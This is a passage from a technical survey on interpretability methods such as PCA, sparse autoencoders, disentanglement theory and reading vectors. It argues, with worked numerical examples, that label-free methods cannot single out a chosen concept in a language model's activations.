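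A single principal component can hold almost all the variance in a real language model's activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this for Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 65,705 activations from 88 articles. From layer 3 to layer 6, the first component accounts for more than 92 per cent of the variance and the second for less than 1 per cent. In randomly initialised copies of the model, the first component accounts for 4 or 5 per cent, so training produces the imbalance.

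Such a dominant component may not matter much for the model's predictions. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, two of 768 dimensions hold 90 per cent of the variance after block 3. Its experiment keeps only the leading principal components in blocks 3 to 8 and then measures perplexity, which is roughly the number of next tokens over which the model spreads its probability. With 8 components, which hold about 95 per cent of the variance, perplexity was 3,441. With 256 components, which hold 99.9 per cent, it was still 145. The paper's proposed explanation is that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to changes along it, and PCA measures only the variance.

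GPT-2 may be an extreme case. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) confirms the result for its final layer, where keeping 32 components raised perplexity from 29 to 269. But in the other models tested, variance was spread over many more directions, and the directions with the most variance were roughly the ones each model needed.

The leading principal components can miss a concept even when none of them dominates. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a language model on one dataset and then on another. A linear probe could distinguish the two datasets from the model's activations, so the model had a direction for how recently it had learned something. But on a plot of the first two principal components, the activations for the two datasets overlapped completely. The first component held less than 7 per cent of the variance, the second less than 6, and the first ten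 together less than 30, so the signal was among the many directions with less variance.

How much variance a concept accounts for can also depend on how hard it was to learn. *Representation biases* (2025) describes networks that rely on an easy and a hard feature in similar ways to produce their output, but the easy feature accounted for about ten times as much of the variance in the networks' activations. Someone who summarized such a network's computation by its leading components would find the easy feature and could well overlook the hard one.

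### Two approaches to image generators

In 2020, two groups, one using labels and one not, looked for directions in generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN's generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image. Moving that vector along the right direction can make a generated face look older or change the angle of the head.

In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) began with five attributes: pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. They trained a classifier on labelled photographs and used it to score 500,000 generated faces. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and trained a linear classifier on 70 per cent of them to separate the two groups by their vectors. They took the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary as the attribute's direction. In one of the two generators they studied, every boundary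 classified more than 95 per cent of the held-out faces correctly. To add another attribute, they needed only a classifier to score faces for it.

Their directions mixed attributes that were correlated in the training photographs, such as age, gender and eyeglasses, so making a face older also tended to make it male. They corrected this by subtracting from the age direction *n*₁ its projection onto the gender direction *n*₂, which gives *n*₁ − (*n*₁·*n*₂)*n*₂. This was possible because they had a labelled direction for each attribute.

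In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) drew random vectors, passed them through the first part of the StyleGAN generator, and ran PCA on the results. They then used a slider to move images along each component, and named the component if they recognised the change. They contrasted this exploration with asking a network to "show me your representation for smile".

For faces, the first component controlled gender fairly cleanly, while the second combined gender with head rotation. Applying the second component only to the generator's first three layers gave a purer rotation. Large changes in viewpoint and layout occurred only in the first 20 components. No component moved the face sideways, because the training photographs had been carefully aligned and so lacked this variation.

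Härkönen and colleagues compared some of their edits with those of earlier supervised methods. Several looked much the same, though other things, such as the hair, tended to change as well. They had found the matching edits by hand, using the sliders. PCA can therefore return a direction for a familiar attribute, but in this case a person still had to recognise it.

Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, also found that PCA-based edits could change several attributes at once. They got better results from independent component analysis, which looks for scores that are statistically independent, not just uncorrelated.

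### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder drops PCA's requirement of right angles and its limit of *d* directions, but may use only a few directions for each activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard design. For an activation *x*, the encoder computes the code *z*, and the decoder computes the reconstruction *x̂*:

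*z* = ReLU(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*) + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*

The encoder matrix *W*_enc has one row per hidden unit. Each unit takes the dot product of its row with *x* − *b*, adds its own bias from *b*_enc, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The decoder matrix *W*_dec has one column per unit, and these columns are the dictionary. An SAE feature therefore has two vectors, a row that detects it and a column that the decoder adds, which corresponds to the distinction between reading and writing directions. Training adjusts both matrices and the biases to minimise, on average over a large collection of activations,

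loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the code's entries multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ leads to fewer active units and a worse reconstruction.

Classical sparse coding, which predates language models, solves a separate optimisation problem to find the best code for each activation. This problem is computationally intractable in general when the number of active units is limited. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a single matrix multiplication in its encoder, which lets it work at a scale that the older algorithms cannot reach. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million units on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

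Because the encoder is so simple, it may not find the best code. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, doubt that it can learn the solutions to the sparse coding problem. They also show that two training runs on the same data are likely to give different dictionaries and codes.

A principal component can have positive and negative scores, so a single component can have male faces at one end and female faces at the other. A standard sparse autoencoder needs two units with opposite directions to represent both ends, because its ReLU allows no negative entries in the code. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that trained dictionaries often contain such pairs.

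### A worked forward pass

Consider a dictionary with three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that the rows of the encoder are the same three vectors and all the biases are zero. For the activation (3, 4), the encoder computes the dot products

- 1 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 3
- 0 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 4
- 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5

All three are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged and the code is (3, 4, 5). The decoder then adds 3 × (1, 0), 4 × (0, 1) and 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (6, 8). This is twice the activation, because the third direction duplicates what the other two contribute. The squared error is 25.

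There are two simple ways to remove the duplication. The code (3, 4, 0) uses the first two directions, and the code (0, 0, 5) uses only the third. An encoder with the rows (1, −0.75), (−4/3, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) computes the second code. Both codes rebuild (3, 4) exactly, but the second has a lower L1 penalty, 5λ compared with (3 + 4)λ = 7λ for the first.

If (1, 0) stands for French and (0, 1) for legal language, the penalty is lower for a single feature for French legal text than for separate features for the two properties, even though a person would probably find the separate features more useful. The L1 penalty for rebuilding (3, 4) exactly from directions of length one is at least 5, the length of the activation itself, because the length of a sum of vectors is never more than the sum of their lengths. For any single activation, the penalty is therefore lowest when the dictionary has a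 direction that points straight at it. A penalty on the number of active units would also be lower for the single feature, which uses one unit instead of two.

Taken to its extreme, this preference gives a useless result. Gao and colleagues note that an autoencoder with unlimited units, only one of them active at a time, could rebuild everything perfectly by having a direction for every possible activation. Such an autoencoder would have no structure. In practice the number of units is limited, and other directions may be useful more often than a merged one. French legal text therefore gets its own unit only if the combination is common enough.

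The merged direction also cannot replace both separate directions if each property sometimes occurs alone. With only (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) in the dictionary, rebuilding a purely legal activation such as (0, 4) would require coefficients of 5 on the second direction and −3 on the first, but the code cannot contain negative values. In a small experiment in *A is for Absorption* (2024), a sparse autoencoder recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but merged two of their directions when one feature occurred only with the other.

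Merging also depends on the number of units. The simulations in *Feature Hedging* (2025) used two features that were correlated but could each occur alone. An autoencoder with too few units mixed them when the L1 penalty was weak, but not when it was strong. An autoencoder with enough units for both learned the true features. So a sparse autoencoder can separate two properties even when they are correlated.

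### Four ways to enforce sparsity

Sparsity means that few units are active, so researchers would ideally penalise the number of active units, known as L0. But a small change in a weight usually leaves this number the same, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot use it to adjust the weights. The L1 penalty has a useful gradient, but it also has two side effects.

The first is shrinkage. If only the third unit in the example is active, with value *z*, the loss is (5 − *z*)² + λ*z*. This is smallest at *z* = 5 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the unit outputs 4.5 instead of the correct value, 5. By the same calculation, if a property adds a vector shorter than λ/2, at right angles to everything else, the loss is smallest when the code leaves that property out, even if it is meaningful.

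The second side effect is that training can lower the penalty without making the code sparser. Halving every entry of the code and doubling every decoder column halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder column at one, according to *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). They can instead multiply each unit's penalty by the length of its column.

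**TopK** autoencoders, which Gao and colleagues adapted to language models, have no penalty. The encoder computes all the dot products, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero, so training only has to minimise the reconstruction error. In the first forward pass above, the dot products were 3, 4 and 5. With *k* = 1, only the 5 would remain, and the decoder would rebuild (3, 4) exactly. Dropping the penalty removes the shrinkage, and choosing *k* sets the number of active units directly. Gao and colleagues found that, without precautions, up to 90 per cent of the units became dead, meaning that they stopped activating altogether. To reduce this number, they initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trained the dead units to reconstruct some of the remaining error. Even in their largest autoencoder, only 7 per cent of the units then stayed dead.

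A fixed *k* gives simple and complicated activations the same number of units. **BatchTopK**, the method of *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), applies the limit to a whole batch instead. For a batch of 100 activations and *k* = 32, it keeps the 3,200 largest values, wherever they occur, so one activation might use 50 units and another 10. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that this amounts to minimising the reconstruction error under a limit on the average number of active units. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch, so that a text's code does not depend on which other texts are processed with it.

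**JumpReLU** autoencoders give each unit its own threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues motivate this with a unit whose dot product is high when its feature is present and low, but not always negative, when the feature is absent. Suppose the two values are 5 and 0.8. A ReLU outputs both, so the unit is active when it shouldn't be. Lowering the bias by 1 changes the 0.8 to 0 but also reduces the 5 to 4. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 outputs 5 and 0.

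The loss for this design penalises the number of active units directly, which brings back the problem of the missing gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues observed that although the loss for a single activation jumps as a threshold moves, the average loss over many activations changes smoothly. They estimate the slope of this average from the dot products that fall within a narrow window around the threshold. Raising the threshold turns some units off, which lowers the penalty by λ for each one but makes the reconstruction worse. Training moves the threshold towards the point where these two effects balance.

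They compared the designs on Gemma 2 9B, using autoencoders with about 131,000 units. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK and often slightly better. Randomly chosen features from the different designs scored as similarly interpretable in human ratings and automated tests. Barez and colleagues add that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably improve results in applications.

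### The wrong number of active units

Better reconstruction can be misleading. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they knew the correct dictionary. Their simplest case had five features at right angles to one another, each present in 40 per cent of the activations, so an activation contained two on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four.

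A BatchTopK autoencoder with an average of two active units learned the five features perfectly. When the researchers lowered the average to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, training moved away from it. The directions for four of the features each took on some of the fifth feature, which was correlated with them. When the correlation was made negative, the directions took on a negative amount of the fifth feature. The researchers suggest that in a real model, the feature for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component for Harry Potter, only because the two rarely occur together.

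Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the wrong dictionary learned by an autoencoder with the correct one, using 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. With a limit of 5 active units, the autoencoder reached a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88. The autoencoder had a lower error because its directions included a little of other features that usually occur with the main one, which made up for some of the features that the limit excluded. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when the limit is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it wherever it starts.

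Setting the limit too high also produced mixed features, though many of the correct ones survived. To find the right limit without knowing the true features, the researchers propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between dictionary directions, which was lowest at the correct limit in their simulations. On this basis they conclude that most sparse autoencoders in common use have too few active units. The simulations assume that a correct dictionary of linear features exists, which is uncertain for a language model. But they show that a lower loss can accompany worse features even when all the method's assumptions hold.

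### Nested dictionaries and transcoders

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the Russian dolls, try to counteract the pull towards narrow features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents the design, which trains several dictionaries of increasing size inside one another. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives the loss, leaving aside an auxiliary term, as a sum over the nested sizes:

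loss = Σₘ ‖*x* − *x̂*ₘ‖²

where *x̂*ₘ is the reconstruction from only the first *m* units. If the sizes are 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, say, the first 1,000 units have to rebuild the activation alone as well as contributing to the two larger reconstructions. It would be wasteful to use one of them for something as narrow as French legal text, so they tend to learn broad features and leave the details to later units. The design can reduce feature splitting, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that it does not guarantee the same features in every training run.

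Transcoders change the target of the reconstruction. Each layer of a language model contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which applies a nonlinear transformation to the activation. A sparse autoencoder can describe the activation before or after this step but not the step itself. A transcoder takes the block's input, *h*_in, and predicts its output, *h*_out:

*z* = ReLU(*W*_enc *h*_in + *b*_enc), *h*_out ≈ *W*_dec *z* + *b*

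Its loss has the same two parts as before, but the error is now the difference between the predicted and actual output. Representing an input property that doesn't affect the block's output therefore doesn't reduce the error, however much that property varies.

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers can then replace every MLP with its predicted output and trace how features influence one another. Barez and colleagues report that in an 18-layer model, the version with these replacements had the same most likely next token as the original for only about half of the prompts. Crosscoders, a related design, compute a single code from the activations of several layers and reconstruct all of those activations from it, so one feature can represent something that persists across layers.

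### What each objective rewards

PCA chooses the directions with the most variance. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately from a code with small entries or few active ones. The two criteria overlap because both use squared error, and *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) points out that autoencoders consequently also favour features with high variance. Like PCA, a sparse autoencoder tends to miss a property that is present on every input, because the bias *b* can add it without activating any units. A sparse autoencoder is more likely than PCA to find a rare property that is strong when it occurs, because it has many more units than PCA has components, and a unit doesn't make the code less sparse on inputs where it is inactive.

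The researcher chooses the layer, the texts, the number of units and the value of λ or *k*. Everything else in these objectives comes from the activations. None of the terms contains a label, a description or any other reference to a concept.

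## The argument that a method without labels cannot target a given concept

The absence of any concept from these objectives suggests an argument for the claim by Naowarat and colleagues that unsupervised methods cannot analyse a given concept. It has four steps:

1. The output of an unsupervised method depends only on the distribution of the activations.
2. That distribution does not determine which labelling of the inputs the researcher has in mind.
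3. So the output is the same whichever concept the researcher meant.
4. So linking any part of the output to the concept takes a further step, which brings in labels or a description.

Steps 1 and 2 are assumptions. If they hold, the other two are hard to avoid.

### Four activations and two concepts

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and a collection of texts produces only four different activations, all equally common: (5, 1), (5, −1), (−5, 1) and (−5, −1). The sign of the first coordinate shows whether a text is in French or English, and the sign of the second shows whether it describes a woman or a man.

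A researcher interested in language labels the texts as French or English and subtracts the class means. The French texts average (5, 0) and the English ones (−5, 0), so the difference in means is (10, 0). A colleague interested in gender labels the same activations as being about women or men. The means are then (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their difference is (0, 2), at right angles to the direction for language.

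PCA gives both researchers the same answer, whichever concept they want. The covariance matrix is diag(25, 1), so the first component is (1, 0), which accounts for 25/26 of the variance, or about 96 per cent. This component suits the researcher who wanted language but is useless to the other, because texts about women and texts about men have the same scores along it.

The second component, (0, 1), is the direction for gender. PCA's full output therefore contains both concepts, but nothing in it shows which is which. Any rule that picks one component from the activations alone will pick the same one for both researchers, and that choice will be wrong for one of them.

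There are seven ways to divide four activations into two groups, and about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide a hundred. PCA returns the same components whichever division we want to study. Most of these divisions are of no interest, but labels can specify any of them. Labelling a division does not guarantee a useful direction, however. For example, one of the seven divisions puts French texts about women together with English texts about men. Both groups then have the mean (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero.

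Now suppose that gender affects the activations as strongly as language does, so that they are (±1, ±1). The covariance matrix is then the identity, and the variance along any direction (cos θ, sin θ) is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. Because no direction has more variance than another, the axes PCA returns depend on chance variation in the sample or on details of the software. It might return (0.71, 0.71), along which French texts about women score 1.41, English texts about men score −1.41 and all the others score zero. Neither component would then match language or gender. The differences in means, (2, 0) and (0, 2), are as easy to compute as before.

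### A theorem about hidden factors

Researchers studying disentanglement face a general version of this problem. They assume that a few factors, such as an object's size, colour and position, generate a set of images, and want to recover each factor as a separate number from the images alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions.

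Let *z* be a vector of two or more independent factors from which a set of images is generated. "Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" proves that there are infinitely many invertible functions *f* for which *f*(*z*) has the same distribution as *z*, although every entry of *f*(*z*) depends on every entry of *z*. The same images could therefore have been generated from *z* or from *z*′ = *f*(*z*). A representation that separates the entries of *z* mixes those of *z*′, and there is no basis in the images alone for preferring either set.

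The proof is easiest to see with two independent Gaussian factors of variance 1, say size and brightness. A plot of their values is a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives

*z*₁′ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2, *z*₂′ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2

Each new factor has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. For Gaussian factors like these, zero covariance means independence. The new pair therefore has the same joint distribution as the old one, but each new factor mixes size and brightness.

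Locatello and colleagues extend this to factors with other distributions in three steps:

1. Convert each factor separately into a Gaussian one, by replacing each value with the Gaussian value at the same percentile.
2. Rotate, so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones.
3. Convert each coordinate back to the original distribution.

Suppose size and brightness are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The pair (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0) when converted to a Gaussian scale, (0.71, 0.71) after a 45-degree rotation, and (0.76, 0.76) when converted back to the original scale. The pair (0.50, 0.50) does not change. Raising the size from 0.50 to 0.84 without changing the brightness therefore changes both new factors. Other angles give other functions, so there are infinitely many.

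*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with unlimited images, whereas simple methods that use labels converge on the right answer as the data grow.

### How far the theorem carries over

The theorem is stronger than the four-step argument in one respect. If the factors are ambiguous, a method's output may contain no direction for the factor the researcher wanted, as when PCA returns the 45-degree axes. But the theorem also needs assumptions that activations may not satisfy.

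The result from Locatello and colleagues assumes independent factors. They expect a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove it. Concepts in text are often dependent, as gender and profession are in the biographies. The four-step argument still applies to such concepts because it requires only two different labellings of the same inputs, however strongly the labellings correlate.

The theorem also allows the factors to combine in any way. The linear representation hypothesis, under which features add up, rules out most of the functions *f*. When independent factors combine linearly and at most one is Gaussian, independent component analysis can recover them. The activations (±1, ±1) are an example. Along the 45-degree axes the two scores are uncorrelated, but they are not independent, because whenever one is 1.41 or −1.41 the other is zero. Independent component analysis therefore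 returns (1, 0) and (0, 1), whereas PCA could return either pair of axes. Their order and signs are arbitrary, so the researcher still has to find out which one is gender.

Finally, the theorem concerns arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues add that real data may have structure that a method can exploit. They conclude that success requires both inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some solutions over others, and data for which the preferred solutions are correct.

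A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a few numbers, adds noise to them and rebuilds the image. On simple artificial datasets, VAEs often give each factor of variation its own number. This is puzzling because their objective, in its general form, has the same value for every rotation of those numbers. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) attributes the success to a simplification in the usual implementation, which adds independent noise to each number. This aligns the numbers with the directions in which similar images vary most, like a local version of PCA. The success therefore depends on those directions matching the factors, as they happen to do in the standard test datasets.

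To test this explanation, they slightly altered every image to change the local pattern of variance while keeping the factors the same. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much more information about each factor the model's most informative number held than its second most informative. On pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, the score of one popular VAE fell from 0.60 to 0.09, close to the 0.06 of an ordinary autoencoder. With random noise of the same size instead, the VAE scored 0.66. The VAE had found the intended factors because they fit the local pattern of variance in the original images.

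Naowarat and colleagues also distinguish their work from disentanglement research, whose measures assume that the true factors are known and that each ideally has its own dimension. They consider this unrealistic for complex human concepts learned from natural data.

### Choices that bring the concept in

Step 1, that the output depends only on the activations, is true once the researcher has fixed the settings and the random seed. But the researcher can have a concept in mind when choosing the settings and the texts that produce the activations.

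The choice of texts can determine which concept PCA finds. In the example with activations (±5, ±1), if the researcher interested in gender runs PCA on the French texts alone, the activations are (5, 1) and (5, −1). Only gender varies, so the first component is (0, 1). PCA has found gender without gender labels, although the researcher had to know the language of each text and realise that differences in language were obscuring gender. Methods based on pairs of contrasting prompts apply the same idea more systematically. The four-step argument is therefore sound only for a fixed collection of activations that the researcher did not select for the concept, such as those from the broad samples of text on which researchers usually train sparse autoencoders.

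The architecture offers much weaker control. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each design of sparse autoencoder suits concepts with a particular geometry. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders work best when a flat boundary separates a concept from the others. TopK autoencoders work best when concepts differ in angle and all occupy the same number of dimensions. In experiments on artificial data and real activations, the autoencoders missed concepts that broke these assumptions. The paper compares this to the result of Locatello and colleagues, and introduces a new autoencoder for concepts that vary in dimension and have curved boundaries. Someone who knows a concept's geometry can therefore choose a suitable design, but many concepts share a geometry. For example, the days of the week and the months of the year both form circles in some language models,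 and a design that suits circles does not favour either of them.

A researcher could also train many models and keep the one that best captures the concept. Locatello and colleagues studied this with more than 12,000 VAEs, covering six training objectives, seven datasets and 50 random seeds. The choice of objective explained only 37 per cent of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. The objective and its strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest was due to the seed. Picking a good model mattered a great deal, but the researchers found no reliable way to do it without labels. Measures such as reconstruction error were a poor guide. Settings chosen with labels on one dataset beat a random choice on another only 59 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50 per cent. An expanded version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled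 Representations* (2020), reached the same conclusion with over 14,000 models and eight datasets. Selecting a sparse autoencoder by how well one of its features predicts gender would be sensible, but it would be a supervised method because the selection uses labels.

### Whether activations can single out a concept

Step 2 is familiar from clustering. In *Image Clustering Conditioned on Text Criteria*, Kwon, Park and colleagues (2023) group the same images by people's actions, location or mood, depending on a text instruction. *Interpretable Text-Guided Image Clustering via Iterative Search* (2025) describes clustering without such information as an ill-posed problem, because a dataset can be divided in many equally valid ways.

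Some divisions of the data are arguably more natural than others. With activations (±5, ±1), k-means with two clusters separates French from English, because this leaves a squared error of 1 per text, compared with 25 for a division by gender. In this sense, language is the main division in these data. But a researcher may have good reasons to study gender instead. For example, a direction for language would not satisfy an employer worried about gender bias in a hiring classifier.

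*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) makes a more ambitious objection by defining concepts so that the data do determine them. Each factor changes the observation in a direction at right angles to the changes that the other factors produce. For instance, making the hair in a portrait longer should alter the picture in a different way from making it darker. The paper proves that the factors are identifiable, even when they are statistically dependent, if every combination of factor values is possible and some technical conditions hold. This result is an exception to the impossibility result because it needs no labels.

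Their own example shows why it does not solve the problem of finding a given concept. The position of a ball on a rectangular field can be described by its coordinates *x* and *y*, or by its distance and angle from the centre. Both descriptions satisfy the condition about right angles. The requirement that all combinations be possible favours *x* and *y*, because the ball can reach the greatest distances only near the corners. Distance from the centre is still a clear concept, and anyone could label a thousand positions with it, but a researcher who wanted it would receive *x* and *y* instead. The data determine a set of factors only after someone has decided what counts as a factor, and the researcher's concept may not be in that set.

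The theorem is also hard to apply to language models in practice, because it assumes far fewer factors than dimensions, whereas superposition means that a model represents more features than it has dimensions.

### Sparsity as a tie-breaker

The main inductive bias of sparse autoencoders is sparsity, which can be a powerful constraint. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that under suitable conditions only one dictionary describes the activations efficiently, apart from reordering. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for extremely sparse features. When such a result applies, the autoencoder's output is not arbitrary, but it is the same for every researcher and may not include the concept a particular researcher wants to study.

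Consider a sparse autoencoder with four units and an L1 penalty that reconstructs the four activations (±5, ±1). It could have one unit each for French, English, women and men, with the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each activation would then use two units, at strengths 5 and 1, and the penalty would be 6λ. Or it could have one unit for each combination, such as French texts about women, pointing at the activation for that combination. Each activation would then use one unit, at strength √26, and the penalty would be about 5.1λ.

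Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, so the one with the combinations has the lower loss because its L1 penalty is smaller. No other dictionary of four units has a loss as low, because the L1 penalty is lowest when every active unit has the same direction as the activation. Sparsity therefore determines the dictionary, up to the order of its units, and this dictionary has no unit for gender or for language. To detect texts about women, a researcher would have to combine two of the four units, and would need labels or a look at the texts to know which two.

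This example does not contradict the theorem of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, which requires the strengths of the features to vary freely. If some texts were more strongly French than others, the merged units would no longer be enough. Their theory also predicts that an autoencoder recovers the most common features in its training data first, so a rare concept may need a very large dictionary. It also implies that two features that always occur together in the training data cannot be told apart, however large the dictionary is.

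A concept can also be spread across several features. In an autoencoder with 131,072 units, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found a feature for food, a narrower one for potatoes and a still narrower one for hash browns. A researcher interested in breakfast might find separate units for hash browns, porridge and coffee, but none for breakfast itself. Breakfast would still be a legitimate concept, and labels for it would be easy to obtain.

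However, a dictionary of this size may well contain a unit that is active on almost exactly the texts a researcher has in mind. The argument does not rule this out, and a larger dictionary makes it more likely. Because the units are unlabeled, the researcher has to find the right one.

### What the further step costs

Step 4 holds even when an unsupervised method works perfectly. Identifiability theorems typically guarantee recovery of the true factors only up to their order and scale. In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) start from this best case and ask how many labelled examples are needed to match the learned variables to the concepts. They prove that this number grows only logarithmically with the number of variables, if the variables are not too strongly correlated.

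In practice, the number of labelled examples needed depends on how cleanly the method has separated the factors. In one of their tests, with ten variables, 10 labelled examples were enough to match 97 per cent of the variables correctly, and 20 were enough to match them all. With a second representation of the same data, whose variables followed the true factors much less closely, the same procedure got 56 per cent wrong with 10 examples, 20 per cent wrong with 100 and 2 per cent wrong with 1,000.

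The logarithm arises because each yes-or-no label can at best rule out half of the remaining candidate units. If exactly one of 131,072 units matches the concept, a researcher needs at least 17 labels to be sure of finding it, since 2¹⁷ = 131,072. Real units are noisy and many are similar, so the actual number of labels will be higher. But it could still be smaller than the number needed to estimate a direction from scratch in a space of several thousand dimensions.

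The researcher can also identify a unit without explicit labels, either by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and recognising the concept, or by having a language model describe each unit and searching the descriptions. Both methods supply the same kind of information as labels. Similarly, the person who stopped at a GANSpace slider because the face had started to smile was using their existing knowledge of what a smile is.

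### Which "cannot" the argument proves

The argument proves the procedural reading of Naowarat and colleagues' remark. A researcher cannot make PCA or a sparse autoencoder target gender rather than language if the activations are fixed and nobody chooses the settings or the trained model with gender in mind.

The argument does not prove that the output is useless for a given concept. In the first example, PCA's second component is exactly the direction for gender, and a few labelled texts are enough to identify it. The argument also does not prove that labelled estimation gives better directions. With activations (±5, ±1), the second component and the difference in means for gender are the same direction, while with (±1, ±1) PCA may miss gender. Which case is closer to a real language model is an empirical question.

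## Methods that use no labels but still aim at a concept

Several well-known methods use no labels during training, yet their output depends on more than the distribution of the activations, which violates an assumption of the four-step argument. In these methods, the researcher either tells the algorithm which activations to compare or builds into the loss a property that the concept should have.

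### Principal components of paired differences

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) looked for a gender direction in word vectors so that they could remove gender stereotypes. They picked ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", and "Mary" and "John". A single pair would have been unreliable because words have several uses ("man" is also a verb and an exclamation). They subtracted one vector from the other in each pair and ran PCA on the ten differences. The first component explained most of the variance, far more than the first component of ten random vectors did, so they took it as the gender direction.

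If every pair had the same difference, PCA's usual subtraction of the mean would leave nothing. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead subtract from each word vector the average of its own pair, and then find the leading eigenvector of

*C* = ¼ Σᵢ *d*ᵢ*d*ᵢᵀ

where *d*ᵢ is the difference for pair *i*. Replacing *d*ᵢ with −*d*ᵢ does not change *C*, so the algorithm makes no use of which word in a pair is the female one. It only needs to know which words belong together.

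The four activations from the previous section, (±5, ±1), whose coordinates stand for language and gender, show how much the pairing matters. There are three ways to sort the four activations into two pairs:

- If the texts in each pair differ only in language, both differences are (10, 0) and the first component is (1, 0), the direction for language.
- If they differ only in gender, both differences are (0, 2) and the first component is (0, 1), the direction for gender.
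- If they differ in both, the differences are (10, 2) and (10, −2). The first component is (1, 0) again, because language has the larger effect.

The activations and the algorithm are the same each time. When the pairs differ only in gender, the first component is gender, even with the activations (±1, ±1), where ordinary PCA could miss it.

Pairs can mix gender with profession, just as labels can. But the person writing the pairs can keep many other things constant, for instance by changing only one word in a sentence.

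### Reading vectors

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, apply this idea to language models and call the resulting direction a reading vector. They use a prompt that names the concept. For happiness, the prompt would contain an instruction to consider the amount of happiness in a text and end with "The amount of happiness is". They record the activation at the last token for each text, subtract the activations in pairs, and take the first principal component of the differences. Between 5 and 128 texts are usually enough. The method can work better when the texts in a pair are similar except for the concept.

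For behaviours such as honesty, the method runs the same text with two prompts, only one of which calls for the behaviour, and takes the difference between the activations. It flips the sign of every second difference so that PCA, which subtracts the mean, does not remove what the differences have in common.

Zou and colleagues describe their procedure as unsupervised, which they see as an advantage because labels can carry annotators' biases. They tested a reading vector for truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On average across three models, choosing the answer with the highest score along the vector was correct 57 to 61 per cent of the time, depending on the texts used to find the vector. Choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability was correct 32 per cent of the time. But they used a few labelled examples, 25 in one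 version, to choose the layer and to decide which end of the vector meant "true". *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, presents a supervised probe as an alternative to PCA in the last step of the same procedure.

### Contrast-consistent search

Labels for true and false statements record what the annotators believe, which may differ from what the model represents as true. Questions that no human can answer have no reliable labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction for truth using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

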